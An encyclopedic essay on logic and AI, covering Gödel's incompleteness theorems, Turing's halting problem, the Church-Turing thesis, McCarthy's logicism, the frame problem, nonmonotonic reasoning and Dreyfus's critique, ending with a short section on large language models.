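# Philosophical foundations of artificial intelligence: logic, the Turing test and the limits of machine proof

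## What did Gödel and Turing prove about formal systems and machines?

The philosophical foundations of artificial intelligence are the arguments, from logic, mathematics and philosophy, about what would count as intelligence in a machine and what machines can do. Many of these arguments rest on mathematics from the 1930s. In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved that formal rules for arithmetic, however well chosen, leave some arithmetical statements neither proved nor refuted. In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary computing machine and proved that no machine of that kind can answer certain precisely stated questions. In both results, "proof" and "machine" have narrow technical meanings, and people who learn of the results second-hand often think Gödel or Turing proved more than they did.

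### Formal systems, with arithmetic as the example

A formal system is a precise language with axioms and rules of inference, in which a machine can check whether a text is a proof. The language fixes which strings of symbols count as statements, the axioms are the starting points, and the rules allow new statements to be derived from earlier ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives a version whose only rule derives B from A and "if A then B". Checking a proof means comparing strings, and nothing in the definition requires understanding them.

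The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has a symbol for zero, a mark ′ for "the next number after", signs for addition, multiplication and equality, variables that range over the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and some logical vocabulary ("not", "and", "if", "for every number", "there is a number"). The number 2 is 0″. Two of the axioms govern addition:

x + 0 = x

x + y′ = (x + y)′

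From these PA proves that 1 + 1 = 2 in three lines. The second axiom gives 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′, the first gives 0′ + 0 = 0′, and so 0′ + 0′ = 0″. PA also contains the principle of induction: if 0 has some property, and the next number always has it whenever a number does, then every number has it. In symbols,

[φ(0) and ∀x(φ(x) → φ(x′))] → ∀x φ(x),

with a separate axiom for each formula φ. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms. That does no harm, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out, checking whether a given sentence is one of them is a routine mechanical task. Take induction away and what remains is essentially a much weaker system with seven axioms, Robinson arithmetic or Q, which is still strong enough for Gödel's first theorem.

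A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if it proves only true statements, and complete if it proves or refutes every statement in its language (to refute a statement is to prove its negation). A statement that a system can neither prove nor refute is independent of that system. Soundness implies consistency, since a statement and its negation are never both true, but a consistent system may still prove falsehoods.

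An inconsistent system is trivially complete, because it proves every statement. It is harder for a system to be both consistent and complete, but some are. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that the arithmetic of addition without multiplication is complete, and Alfred Tarski later showed the same for Euclidean geometry and for the elementary theory of the real numbers. So it was reasonable to hope that all of mathematics might have a consistent and complete system.

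### What Hilbert wanted

David Hilbert, the leading mathematician at Göttingen, hoped for it most publicly. Classical mathematics makes free use of infinite collections, and Hilbert wanted to show that this was safe. Zach, in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, describes the plan of 1921 as having two parts. Hilbert would formalize classical mathematics in axiomatic systems, then prove those systems consistent by restricted, "finitary" means. Finitary reasoning deals only with concrete finite objects, such as strings of symbols. A formal proof about infinite sets is still a finite string, so a finitary argument might show that no proof in the system ends in 0 = 1.

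One technique, epsilon substitution, was meant to remove the unbounded phrases "for every number" and "there is a number" from a formal proof, so that the proof no longer relied on anything infinite. But according to Zach (2026), in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, later work showed that the consistency proof itself reintroduces the infinite.

Hilbert also wanted a mechanical method for determining whether any given formula of first-order logic (the logic of "not", "and", "every" and "some") is provable in that logic. This was his decision problem, the *Entscheidungsproblem*. In 1928 he and Wilhelm Ackermann called it the main problem of mathematical logic and wrote that they expected a positive answer. A theory with finitely many axioms proves a statement B exactly when logic proves "if the axioms hold, then B", so a positive solution would have turned the search for proofs in every such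 theory into calculation.

The method had to be what logicians call effective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines an effective method as a finite set of exact instructions that produces the result in finitely many steps, that a person could in principle follow with paper and pencil, and that requires no insight or ingenuity. Producing such a method is enough to show that one exists, but showing that none exists requires a definition that covers all effective methods, and nobody had one in 1928.

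### Turing's machines

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, found a definition by looking at what a person does when calculating by rote. The person writes symbols on paper, sees only a few at a time, and acts on what is in view and on the stage the work has reached. Turing reduced the paper to a tape of squares, each of them blank or holding one symbol from a finite stock. A Turing machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of finitely many states. Its state and the scanned symbol together fix the next move: whether to print or erase, whether to shift one square left or right, and which state comes next. His first example prints 0 1 0 1 0 1 without end, using every second square:

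| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | move right | 3 |
| 3 | print 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | move right | 1 |

Turing then replaced each symbol in such a table with a digit, so that the whole table became a single number. For the machine in the example, the number is 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317.

This allows one machine to take another as input. Turing wrote out the full table of a universal machine, which reads the description of any machine from its tape and carries out that machine's moves one by one. In practice, as Aaronson notes in *PHYS771 Lecture 3*, this means nobody has to build one machine for email and another for playing DVDs. In theoretical terms, it means that programs are data, and a program can receive its own text as input.

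### No program decides halting

Some programs stop and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which. Take a program that runs through all positive whole numbers a, b and c and all whole-number exponents n above 2, and stops if it finds a case where aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The essay *computability and complexity* observes that asking whether a program like this stops amounts to asking whether Fermat's last theorem is true, a question that took mathematicians centuries to settle. The halting problem asks whether a single program can answer every question of this type, always halting with the right answer. If one can, halting is called decidable.

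The halting problem is undecidable. The usual proof, as presented in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024), is short.

1. Suppose a program H decides halting. Given any program p and any input x, H always stops, with "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if p runs forever on x.
2. Use H to build a new program q. Given a program p, q first runs H to find out whether p halts when its input is p's own text.
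3. If H returns "yes", q enters an endless loop. If H returns "no", q stops at once.
4. Run q on its own text. If q halts, then H returned "yes", so q loops forever. If q runs forever, then H returned "no", so q halts.

Both cases are contradictory. Every step in building q was routine apart from the use of H, so H cannot exist. Rice's theorem later extended this conclusion from halting to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

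If a program halts, we can confirm this by running it until it stops. But no program can identify every program that runs forever without also misidentifying some that halt.

Turing's paper contains neither this proof nor the halting problem, though textbooks usually credit the proof to him. His machines print the digits of infinite decimals and are not meant to stop. He studied whether a machine prints infinitely many digits, and called a machine that does so circle-free. If some machine could test for this, one could build another that goes through all the description numbers in order, tests each, and on finding the k-th circle-free machine, calculates that machine's k-th digit and writes it down. Each stage finishes, so this new machine is circle-free. But when it reaches its own number, it has to calculate the same digit it is about to write. It never gets past that point, which contradicts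 its being circle-free.

Turing derived from this that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a given symbol. This problem is equivalent to the halting problem. Hamkins and Nenu trace the familiar self-referential argument to Stephen Kleene in 1952 and the name "halting problem" to Martin Davis in 1958, but they still think it is reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

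### From halting to incompleteness

Arithmetic can describe computation, which connects machines with Gödel's subject. *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorem via Undecidability of the Halting Problem* explains the key lemma: for any Turing machine M and any input, there is a formula using only addition, multiplication, order and logic that some number satisfies if and only if M accepts that input. The number encodes the machine's run, so "M halts" becomes a sentence of the form "there is a number x such that...". If M halts, PA and even Q can prove the sentence, because the proof only has to exhibit the finite run and check it.

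Because no method can decide halting, Hilbert's decision problem has no solution. The seven axioms of Q can be joined into one sentence, A. If M halts, logic proves "if A, then M halts". If M runs forever, logic does not prove that sentence, because A is true, "M halts" is false, and valid logic never leads from a truth to a falsehood. A method for deciding what logic proves would therefore also decide whether M halts. The American logician Alonzo Church reached the same result by a different route and published it a few months before Turing. Hilbert and Ackermann removed their optimistic sentence from the 1938 edition of their book.

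Incompleteness follows easily from the undecidability of the halting problem. In his post *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues roughly as follows. Suppose a formal system T for arithmetic is both sound and complete. To find out whether a program M halts, we could go through all finite strings of symbols in order of length and stop at the first that is a proof in T of either "M halts" or "M does not halt". The search would end because T is complete, and its result would be correct because T is sound. It would therefore decide the halting problem, which no program can do, so any sound formal system for arithmetic must be incomplete.

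PA proves every true statement that a machine halts, so the argument also shows that, if PA is sound, some machine runs forever although PA cannot prove that it does. We can add the missing statement as an axiom, but the enlarged system is also a sound formal system, so there is another machine that runs forever although the new system cannot prove that it does.

### The Gödel sentence

Gödel did not have Turing machines in 1931, and he wanted a stronger result than this argument gives. In 1930 he was trying to advance Hilbert's programme by proving the consistency of analysis from arithmetic when he found that arithmetic cannot define arithmetical truth. Since arithmetic can define provability, this already implied some incompleteness. But several of the philosophers around him in Vienna distrusted the notion of truth, so Gödel looked for a proof that avoided it and produced a specific independent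 sentence.

The first step is to code each formula as a number, by numbering the symbols and combining the resulting sequence into a single number. If "0" has the number 1 and "=" the number 2, the formula 0 = 0 becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1, which can be coded as 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factorizing 90 gives the formula back. Proofs are sequences of formulas, so they have code numbers too. Checking a proof is mechanical, and arithmetic can express any mechanical check, so there is an arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) that holds exactly when x is the code of a proof in T of the formula with code y. The formula "There is an x such that Prf(x, y)", abbreviated Prov(y), then expresses that the formula with code y is provable in T. The notation ⌜S⌝ stands for the code of a sentence S.

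The second step is self-reference, by the same manoeuvre as feeding q its own text. Let sub(n) be the code of the sentence that results from taking the formula with code n and putting the number n itself in place of its variable. Given any property A that arithmetic can express, consider the formula "sub(x) has property A". It has some code b. Now put b in for x. The result is a sentence D, "sub(b) has property A", and sub(b) is by construction the code of D. So T proves that D holds exactly if ⌜D⌝ has property A. Choosing "not provable in T" for A gives the Gödel sentence G, for which T proves

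G ↔ not Prov(⌜G⌝).

People often gloss G as "I am not provable". The encyclopedia entry on incompleteness advises caution with this reading, since the construction guarantees only that G and the statement that G is not provable have the same truth value, which is all the proof needs.

Suppose T proves G. Then some number codes that proof, and a calculation in T verifies this, so T proves Prov(⌜G⌝). By the equivalence, T also proves not-G, so T is inconsistent. Hence if T is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true because G is equivalent to the statement that no number codes a proof of G.

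Refuting G is a different matter, and here consistency is not enough. Suppose T is consistent but proves not-G. Then T proves that some number codes a proof of G. Yet no number does, and T can check each one in turn, proving that 0 does not, that 1 does not, and so on forever. No two of these theorems contradict each other outright. Gödel ruled the situation out with a stronger assumption, omega-consistency: a system is omega-consistent if it never proves "there is a number with property P" while also proving of every particular number that it lacks P. (He needed this only for the simple kind of existence claim that Prov makes, a restriction that logicians call 1-consistency.)

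In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption by changing the sentence. He replaced "there is a proof of S" with "there is a proof of S, and no proof of not-S has a smaller code". Let R be the sentence that T proves equivalent to its own unprovability in this modified sense, and suppose T is consistent. If T proved R, it could also prove, by checking the finitely many smaller codes, that none of them belongs to a refutation of R, and so prove not-R. If T refuted R, it could also prove, by checking the finitely many codes up to that of the refutation, that none of them belongs to a proof of R, and so prove R. Either way T would be inconsistent, so T neither proves nor refutes R. This gives the modern form of the first incompleteness theorem, that every consistent formal system containing a modest amount of arithmetic is incomplete.

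Aaronson shows that Turing machines alone can yield this stronger version, with a small change to the halting problem. The new problem is to write a program that takes any yes-or-no program and input, always stops, and correctly predicts the output if there is one. If the given program runs forever, either prediction is acceptable. A consistent, complete T would supply such a predictor by proof search, since T proves every true statement about what a program outputs and never proves the opposite. But no such predictor can exist, because it would be wrong about a program that runs the predictor on itself and outputs the reverse. Avigad's *Incompleteness via the halting problem* (2005) uses the undecidability of halting to explain the Gödel sentence.

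### Consistency from the inside

Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem in a discussion at Königsberg on 7 September 1930. John von Neumann was in the audience, and on 20 November he wrote to Gödel about a corollary he had found. This corollary, now called the second incompleteness theorem, is that no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

The consistency statement Con(T) is the arithmetical sentence "not Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝)". Recall the first half of Gödel's argument: if T is consistent, T does not prove G. That reasoning is elementary and concerns only finite strings, so one can code it as arithmetic and carry it out inside T. Formalizing it is, as Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel’s theorems*, puts it, essentially what the proof of the second theorem involves. The result is that T proves

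Con(T) → G.

If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G. A consistent T does not prove G, so it does not prove Con(T) either.

The formalization is laborious. Hilbert's collaborator Paul Bernays did most of the work on the first detailed version, in 1939. The result also depends on how one expresses provability. With Rosser's modified notion of provability, a system can prove its own "consistency", but that sentence no longer has the intended meaning. In 1955 Martin Löb stated the now-standard conditions for a provability formula and the theorem that determines exactly which claims about its own soundness a system can prove.

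The second theorem also gives an example of a system that is consistent but not sound. If PA is consistent, it cannot refute the statement "PA is inconsistent", so adding that statement to PA as an axiom produces another consistent system. The new system is unsound because the added axiom is false. It is also not omega-consistent, because it proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, yet proves of each particular number that it does not code such a proof.

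Gödel's second incompleteness theorem damaged Hilbert's programme indirectly. A system's proof of its own consistency would have given little assurance, since an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. But if PA cannot prove Con(PA), neither can any weaker system inside PA, and finitary reasoning was supposed to be weaker. Most logicians conclude, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert’s Program* reports, that the programme cannot be carried out as Hilbert conceived it. Work on consistency proofs nevertheless continued after 1931. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent using a form of induction that goes beyond PA. Mackereth (2024), in *The Philosophical Significance of Gödel’s Dialectica Translation*, notes that Hilbert's school worked on consistency proofs for decades, and that Gödel himself offered one for arithmetic in 1958, from an extended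 finitary standpoint.

### The Church-Turing thesis

The halting theorem is about Turing machines. The conclusion that no step-by-step method of any kind decides halting also requires the Church-Turing thesis, which is that a Turing machine can calculate anything a step-by-step method can. Gödel's theorem also owes its generality to this idea. In 1931 Gödel proved it only for one comprehensive system and certain extensions of it. He later said that Turing's analysis made it possible to define "formal system" in general, as any mechanical procedure for producing formulas.

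It is a thesis because "step-by-step method", unlike "Turing machine", has no mathematical definition. Turing wrote that all arguments for it are bound to be "fundamentally, appeals to intuition", and in 1954 he remarked that a closely related claim is better suited to propaganda than to proof.

The evidence is still very good. Church's definition and several later ones looked nothing like Turing's, yet they all pick out exactly the same functions. The logician Georg Kreisel objected that the definitions could agree and still share a systematic error. Turing's own analysis of the human calculator is a better reply to this objection. If a person can distinguish only finitely many symbols and states of mind, and can take in only a bounded stretch of paper at once, then a Turing machine can do that person's work. This conditional is close to a theorem, so only its premises are open to doubt.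 Gödel did come to doubt that the states of mind are finite in number, because he thought the mind keeps developing and its distinguishable states might increase without limit.

Some logicians think the Church-Turing thesis can be proved. Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich derived a version of it from axioms about computation in 2008, and in 2013 Saul Kripke argued that it follows from Gödel's earlier completeness theorem for first-order logic, if computation is a kind of deduction which that logic can express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that an axiomatic proof convinces only those who already accept the axioms as a correct account of the informal notion of computation. The objection seems right, and it applies to Kripke's premise too. These arguments still appeal to intuition, though the appeal is smaller and easier to inspect.

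The thesis concerns what a person can do by rote, so a device that could do more would not refute it. A machine that took one moment over its first step, half a moment over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on would finish infinitely many steps within two moments. It could write 0 on an answer square, simulate a program M, and change the 0 to 1 if M halted. After two moments, the square would show whether M halts. Nobody could follow that procedure with a pencil, so the thesis would still hold. Whether anything similar is physically possible is an empirical question. Nesterov doubts that anybody believes in such devices, but Hajnal Andréka and two colleagues have suggested that humans might one day build a computer that uses gravity's slowing of time to do the same thing.

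Church's thesis does not imply that a digital computer can simulate the brain's operations, although the philosopher John Searle wrote in 1992 that this follows trivially. Turing's arguments were about rule-following with paper and pencil, so they don't support a claim about neurons. A computer may well be able to simulate a brain, but that depends on physical law, and whether a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system as accurately as one likes is still an open question. Ordinary digital computers, however, compute nothing that a Turing machine cannot, so the halting theorem applies to the programs that run on them.

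### Three conclusions that do not follow

Gödel showed that for each suitable formal system there is a truth that the system does not prove. Another system can always prove that truth, in one line, by taking it as an axiom. The title of Bischoff (2026), *How the mathematician Gödel proved that not everything can be proven*, is the loosest reading of this result, since it could suggest that some truths escape every system. The wording in Wolchover (2026), *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, is safer because it describes the missing truths as ones that do not follow from "those axioms". The one-line proof gives nobody a reason to believe the new axiom, however, so the currently accepted axioms do impose a real limit. Some arithmetical truths lie beyond ZFC, the set theory that suffices for all ordinary mathematics, and to prove one of them convincingly mathematicians would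 need principles that they do not yet regard as unproblematic.

An open problem is not necessarily undecidable. Fermat's last theorem was open for centuries before Andrew Wiles proved it. Gödel's and Turing's theorems don't show that an arbitrary open problem is undecidable in either of the word's two senses. In Turing's sense, the word applies to a type of question with infinitely many instances. A single yes-or-no question is always decidable, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. In Gödel's sense, "undecidable" means independent of a particular system, and independence must itself be proved, as it was for the continuum hypothesis and ZFC.

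The last mistake is to suppose that the theorems exempt human beings. Neither theorem has a premise about what people can do beyond following rules, and Turing's result applied from the start to people who are following rules. "These machines are humans who calculate", Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote of them in 1947. Gödel's argument shows that G is true if T is consistent, and T proves that conditional too. To conclude that G itself is true, which T cannot prove, a person has to know that T is consistent. No program can decide consistency for formal systems in general. Adding the axiom "M runs forever" to Q gives a system that is consistent exactly if M does run forever, so a test for consistency would decide halting. Whether human insight can do better than every such program is the dispute over mechanism, the thesis that a Turing machine could produce all the mathematics that an idealized human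 mind could. Neither theorem settles this dispute without further premises about the mind.

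## Can intelligence be built from formal logic?

A formal system can describe desks and telephones as well as numbers, and the theorems of Gödel and Turing do not prevent it from being useful for this. From the 1950s on, a group of researchers tried to build intelligent machines this way. Under their approach, called logicism, a machine's knowledge consists of sentences in a formal language, and the machine thinks by deducing further sentences, including sentences about what to do next. The leading logicist was the American computer scientist John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name. Reichgelt (1987) also lists Pat Hayes, Bob Moore, James Allen, Jerry Hobbs and Drew McDermott as logicists, although McDermott had turned against the approach by then.

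Much of the appeal was practical. A person could teach such a machine that a bridge is closed by adding one sentence instead of rewriting part of the program, and every later deduction about routes could use that sentence. Since valid deduction never leads from truths to a falsehood, any false conclusion would trace back to a false sentence that somebody could correct.

### The Logic Theorist

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon designed the first well-known reasoning program, the Logic Theorist, in 1955 and 1956. Its purpose was to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. A program could in principle generate every possible proof, but the number of candidates grows too fast for this to be practical. *The Logic Theory Machine* (Newell and Simon, 1956) describes how the program instead used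 heuristics, rules of thumb that often shorten a search but do not guarantee that it will find a proof.

The program started from the theorem it had to prove and worked backwards. It first tried to obtain the theorem from a known one by substitution. For example, *Principia* has the axiom

(A or A) → A.

Putting not-p for A gives (not-p or not-p) → not-p. *Principia* defines "p → q" as "not-p or q", so the part in brackets is just p → not-p, and the result is theorem 2.01:

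(p → not-p) → not-p.

If substitution failed, the program looked for an easier goal. To prove B, it searched for a known theorem "if A then B" and tried to prove A. To prove "if A then C", it could use a known theorem "if A then B" and try to prove "if B then C". The program added each new goal to a list and repeated the process.

The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica* and found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. The same page says it proved theorems as well as a talented mathematician, which is too generous. These theorems belong to propositional logic, the logic of "not", "or" and "if", which is decidable because a truth table can show whether any formula is valid. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that used a systematic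 method to prove all of the more than 200 propositional theorems in *Principia* within minutes. But Newell and Simon were more interested in how people solve problems than in the theorems, and their heuristics resembled those they had observed in people.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Twenty years later, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1976) stated the general claim they thought such programs supported. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains symbols (physical patterns), expressions made of symbols, and processes that create, copy, change and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. The system interprets an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. A computer does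 this whenever it runs a program stored in its own memory.

Their hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organized to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that any generally intelligent system, human beings included, will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. They used "general intelligence" to mean intelligence of the same scope as human action, with behaviour that suits the system's ends and adapts to the environment in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity.

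Newell and Simon insisted that this was an empirical hypothesis and might be false. They cited two decades of working programs as evidence for sufficiency, and psychological models, some based on records of people thinking aloud, as evidence for necessity. They also cited the lack of any specific rival theory, which is weaker evidence because a rival could still appear. They compared the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, a valuable law even though many diseases have other causes. But the comparison does not fit the claim that symbols are necessary for intelligence, because a single intelligent system without symbols would refute it.

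The claim that physical symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence may be almost empty. According to Wikipedia's *Physical symbol system*, David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau objected that if every signal counts as a symbol, sufficiency follows from the fact that computers are universal, at least for anyone who thinks a computer could simulate a brain. Newell and Simon intended a stronger claim about the architecture of intelligent machines, so most of their hypothesis's content lies in its assertion that such systems are necessary for intelligence.

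### McCarthy's route to the airport

McCarthy wanted a program's symbols to be sentences and its processes to be deductions, though Newell and Simon required neither. His paper "Programs with Common Sense", presented at a symposium in 1958 and published in 1959, proposed a program called the Advice Taker. It would have common sense if it deduced for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of anything people told it and what it already knew.

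In his example, the speaker is at a desk at home and wants to be at the airport. The premises are that the desk and the car are at home, that the home and the airport are in the same county, and that one can walk anywhere within the home and drive anywhere within the county. The program is to reason from these premises as follows.

1. The desk and the car are both at home, so I can walk from the desk to the car.
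2. The car is at home and the home is in the county, so the car is in the county. The airport is too, so once I am at the car I can drive to the airport.
3. Walking to the car and then driving would therefore get me to the airport, which is what I want.
4. If a sequence of actions achieves something I want, I should do the first of them. So I should walk to the car.

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was at the symposium, found it incredible that this conclusion could follow by sound deduction, since a taxi might be cheaper or the traveller might prefer to cancel the flight. The conclusion does follow from the premises, but his examples show that the rule in step 4 is false, and it is hard to see how anyone could repair it by listing the exceptions.

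McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, divided the task into two parts. The epistemological part is to represent the world so that the solution to a problem follows from the sentences in memory, and the heuristic part is to find that solution. They worked on the first part. To set the second aside, they imagined a "Missouri program" (after that state's motto, "Show me") that never looks for proofs. People give it a proof that some action will achieve its goal, and it checks the steps before acting.

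### The frame problem

Even without the search, there was trouble. McCarthy and Hayes described actions in the situation calculus, a use of first-order logic in which some terms stand for situations. If s is a situation and a is an action, do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing a in s. A fluent is anything that may change from one situation to the next, such as whether a cup has broken. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, give this example of an effect axiom (slightly simplified here):

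Fragile(x) → Broken(x, do(drop(x), s)).

Suppose an axiom states that dropping a fragile object breaks it. If somebody drops a red cup, the axiom doesn't imply that the cup is still red. The cup could logically turn green as it falls, unless another axiom rules this out. McCarthy and Hayes met this difficulty when they tried to prove that one person could telephone another. They had to add the assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. Such assumptions are called frame axioms.

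A modest machine might have 50 actions and 100 fluents. McCarthy and Hayes counted one frame axiom for each action-fluent pair, which makes 5,000. Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, counts two per pair in the worst case, one for a fluent that stays true and one for a fluent that stays false, which makes 10,000. If each action changes only two fluents, about 100 effect axioms describe all the changes. Someone must also think of all the frame axioms, and each new action adds up to 200 more.

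The Canadian computer scientist Ray Reiter showed how to avoid writing them out. Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, starts from the effect axioms alone. For the fluent Broken, collect everything that can break an object x (dropping it if it is fragile, or exploding a bomb next to it) and everything that can make it whole again (repairing it). Then assume that these lists leave nothing out. If x was whole before an action and is broken afterwards, the action must be on the first list, and if x was broken and is now whole, the action must be on the second. Together these statements amount to a single successor state axiom:

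Broken(x, do(a, s)) ↔ [a = drop(x) and Fragile(x)]
or [a = explode(b) for some bomb b next to x]
or [Broken(x, s) and a ≠ repair(x)].

Fewer axioms are needed because the variable a ranges over all actions. When a is paint(x), the first two brackets are false and the third reduces to Broken(x, s). The formula therefore implies that painting x doesn't change whether it is broken, without a separate axiom about painting.

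The machine now needs 100 successor state axioms instead of up to 10,000 frame axioms. Another 50 axioms state when each action is possible. It also needs statements that different names stand for different actions, since otherwise painting and dropping could be the same action. Covering every pair of the 50 actions takes 1,225 of these statements, but they are so uniform that a program can generate them.

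The full title of Reiter's paper calls this "a simple solution (sometimes)". Soutchanski explains that it works for actions that happen one at a time, take no time, have definite effects (unlike a coin toss) and have no side effects beyond those in the axioms. Successor state axioms solve what Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, calls the representational frame problem, but they leave the inferential one, because much of the reasoning still has to be done. To work out all 100 fluents after 20 actions, our machine may apply its axioms 2,000 times, nearly always concluding that nothing has changed.

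The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the narrow technical problem as largely solved. Philosophers have since used the name for the wider question of how a thinker can tell which of the things it knows are relevant to the case at hand without checking them all.

### Conclusions that can be withdrawn

In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, but in everyday reasoning, new information can overturn one. McCarthy and Hayes first assumed that if one person looks up another's telephone number and dials it, the two will be in conversation. They then listed ways this could fail: somebody may have torn out the page or inked over the number, the caller may be blind, or the telephone system may be out of order. One can add a condition to the rule for each exception, but there will always be more exceptions.

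McCarthy and Hayes therefore proposed a rule containing the word "normally". Dialling normally leads to a conversation, so the machine may conclude that it probably will, as long as this is consistent with everything else in memory. If the sentence that the telephone system is out of order is added, the machine has to withdraw the conclusion. They warned that the idea was tentative and pointed out that its consistency test is not computable because, as we saw earlier, no program can decide consistency in general. A real machine therefore has to use a weaker test.

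By 1980 McCarthy, Reiter, and McDermott with Jon Doyle had each published a logic for this kind of reasoning, which they called nonmonotonic. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock says that the frame problem had led them to rediscover something philosophers had already studied. Researchers hoped to replace all the frame axioms with one default: an action leaves a fluent unchanged unless the case is abnormal. The machine would then assume as few abnormalities as possible.

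Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, complained that researchers had studied the technical properties of nonmonotonic logics in detail but had mostly not tried them on practical problems. Their own test case became famous as the Yale shooting problem. A man is alive at the start, and someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots him. The axioms state that loading makes the gun loaded, and that shooting a loaded gun is abnormal with respect to the man's being alive and leaves him dead. The question is whether he dies.

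The axioms allow the story we naturally suppose, in which the gun stays loaded during the wait and the man's death is the only abnormality. They also allow a story in which the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait, and this is the only abnormality because the shot then does nothing. Each story contains one abnormality, so the rule of assuming as few as possible does not favor either. The axioms therefore do not imply that the man is dead, as Hanks and McDermott show in their longer paper, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection*.

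Reiter's later method correctly predicts that the gun stays loaded, because waiting is not on the list of things that unload a gun. But this conclusion depends on a person's assurance that the list is complete. If damp also disables the gun, a person has to rewrite the axiom, and the deduction does not help anyone notice the omission.

### Dreyfus and McDermott

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued since the 1960s that the approach was mistaken. *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992), the third version of a 1972 book, denies that human skill rests on facts and rules at all. To use a fact, a person must see that it is relevant, which depends on the situation. If recognizing the situation takes further facts and rules, the person must see which of those are relevant, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because they have bodies, needs and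 practised skills, so they are always in a situation that already matters to them.

The regress can stop at a computer's basic operations, because the hardware performs them without consulting a rule. The argument therefore proves less than it seems to, and leaves Dreyfus with an empirical prediction that nobody would manage to write down enough rules to capture relevance. The logicists' experience with the telephone and gun examples supported that prediction.

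McDermott had worked on logic-based AI himself before he criticized it in "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987). His main target was Hayes's *Naive Physics Manifesto*, which urged researchers to write common-sense knowledge down in first-order logic and leave programs until later. McDermott replied that this makes sense only if most thinking is deduction, because otherwise the sentences don't determine what a machine will conclude. He argued that most thinking is not deduction. A doctor who infers a disease from symptoms chooses an explanation that the symptoms do not imply, and a person with a plan can rarely prove that it will work. Nonmonotonic logic was supposed to handle such reasoning, but the Yale shooting problem had shown how badly it could fail. McDermott concluded that researchers should write programs and treat representations of knowledge as material for those programs to work on.

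Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, compared McDermott, not very seriously, to a disillusioned Communist, and said that the first step was to settle what logicism is. In his notes for a reply, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), McCarthy wrote that the critique raised "some real and some imaginary difficulties" and added others that McDermott had not mentioned. He remained optimistic, though he thought that solving all the problems might take a long time. In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), he also wrote that Hayes's manifesto was on the wrong track, because its way of describing space and time encumbers most common-sense reasoning.

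Among later logicists, Nils Nilsson expected successful systems to combine logic with other techniques, while Selmer Bringsjord argued in "The Logicist Manifesto" (2008) that logic-based AI should become a field of its own, separate from neural networks. He and his colleagues have also developed formal systems that grade the strength of arguments that fall short of proof. This work is a fair answer to the complaint that logicists recognize only deduction, but not to the practical complaint that somebody still has to supply the sentences.

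### After large language models

Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which began in 1984, spent decades entering common-sense knowledge by hand. It collected millions of assertions but never acquired the broad competence that large language models (LLMs) later did. These are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. They can discuss trips to the airport, dropped cups and loaded guns, though nobody wrote axioms for them about any of these.

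McCarthy and Hayes called building "fact manipulators" the best bet, but they allowed that simulated natural selection might produce an intelligent program that nobody understood. They considered this dangerous because the program might get out of control, and they expected their own approach to succeed sooner. Training an LLM is not natural selection, but it also adjusts a program according to its results, without anyone first working out what intelligence is. Contrary to what McCarthy and Hayes expected, this kind of method succeeded first.

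Dreyfus was right about hand-written rules, but LLMs also pose a problem for his view of neural networks. In 1992 he doubted that such networks would generalize as people do unless they shared something like our bodies and needs. LLMs have neither, and they learned much of their common sense from text.

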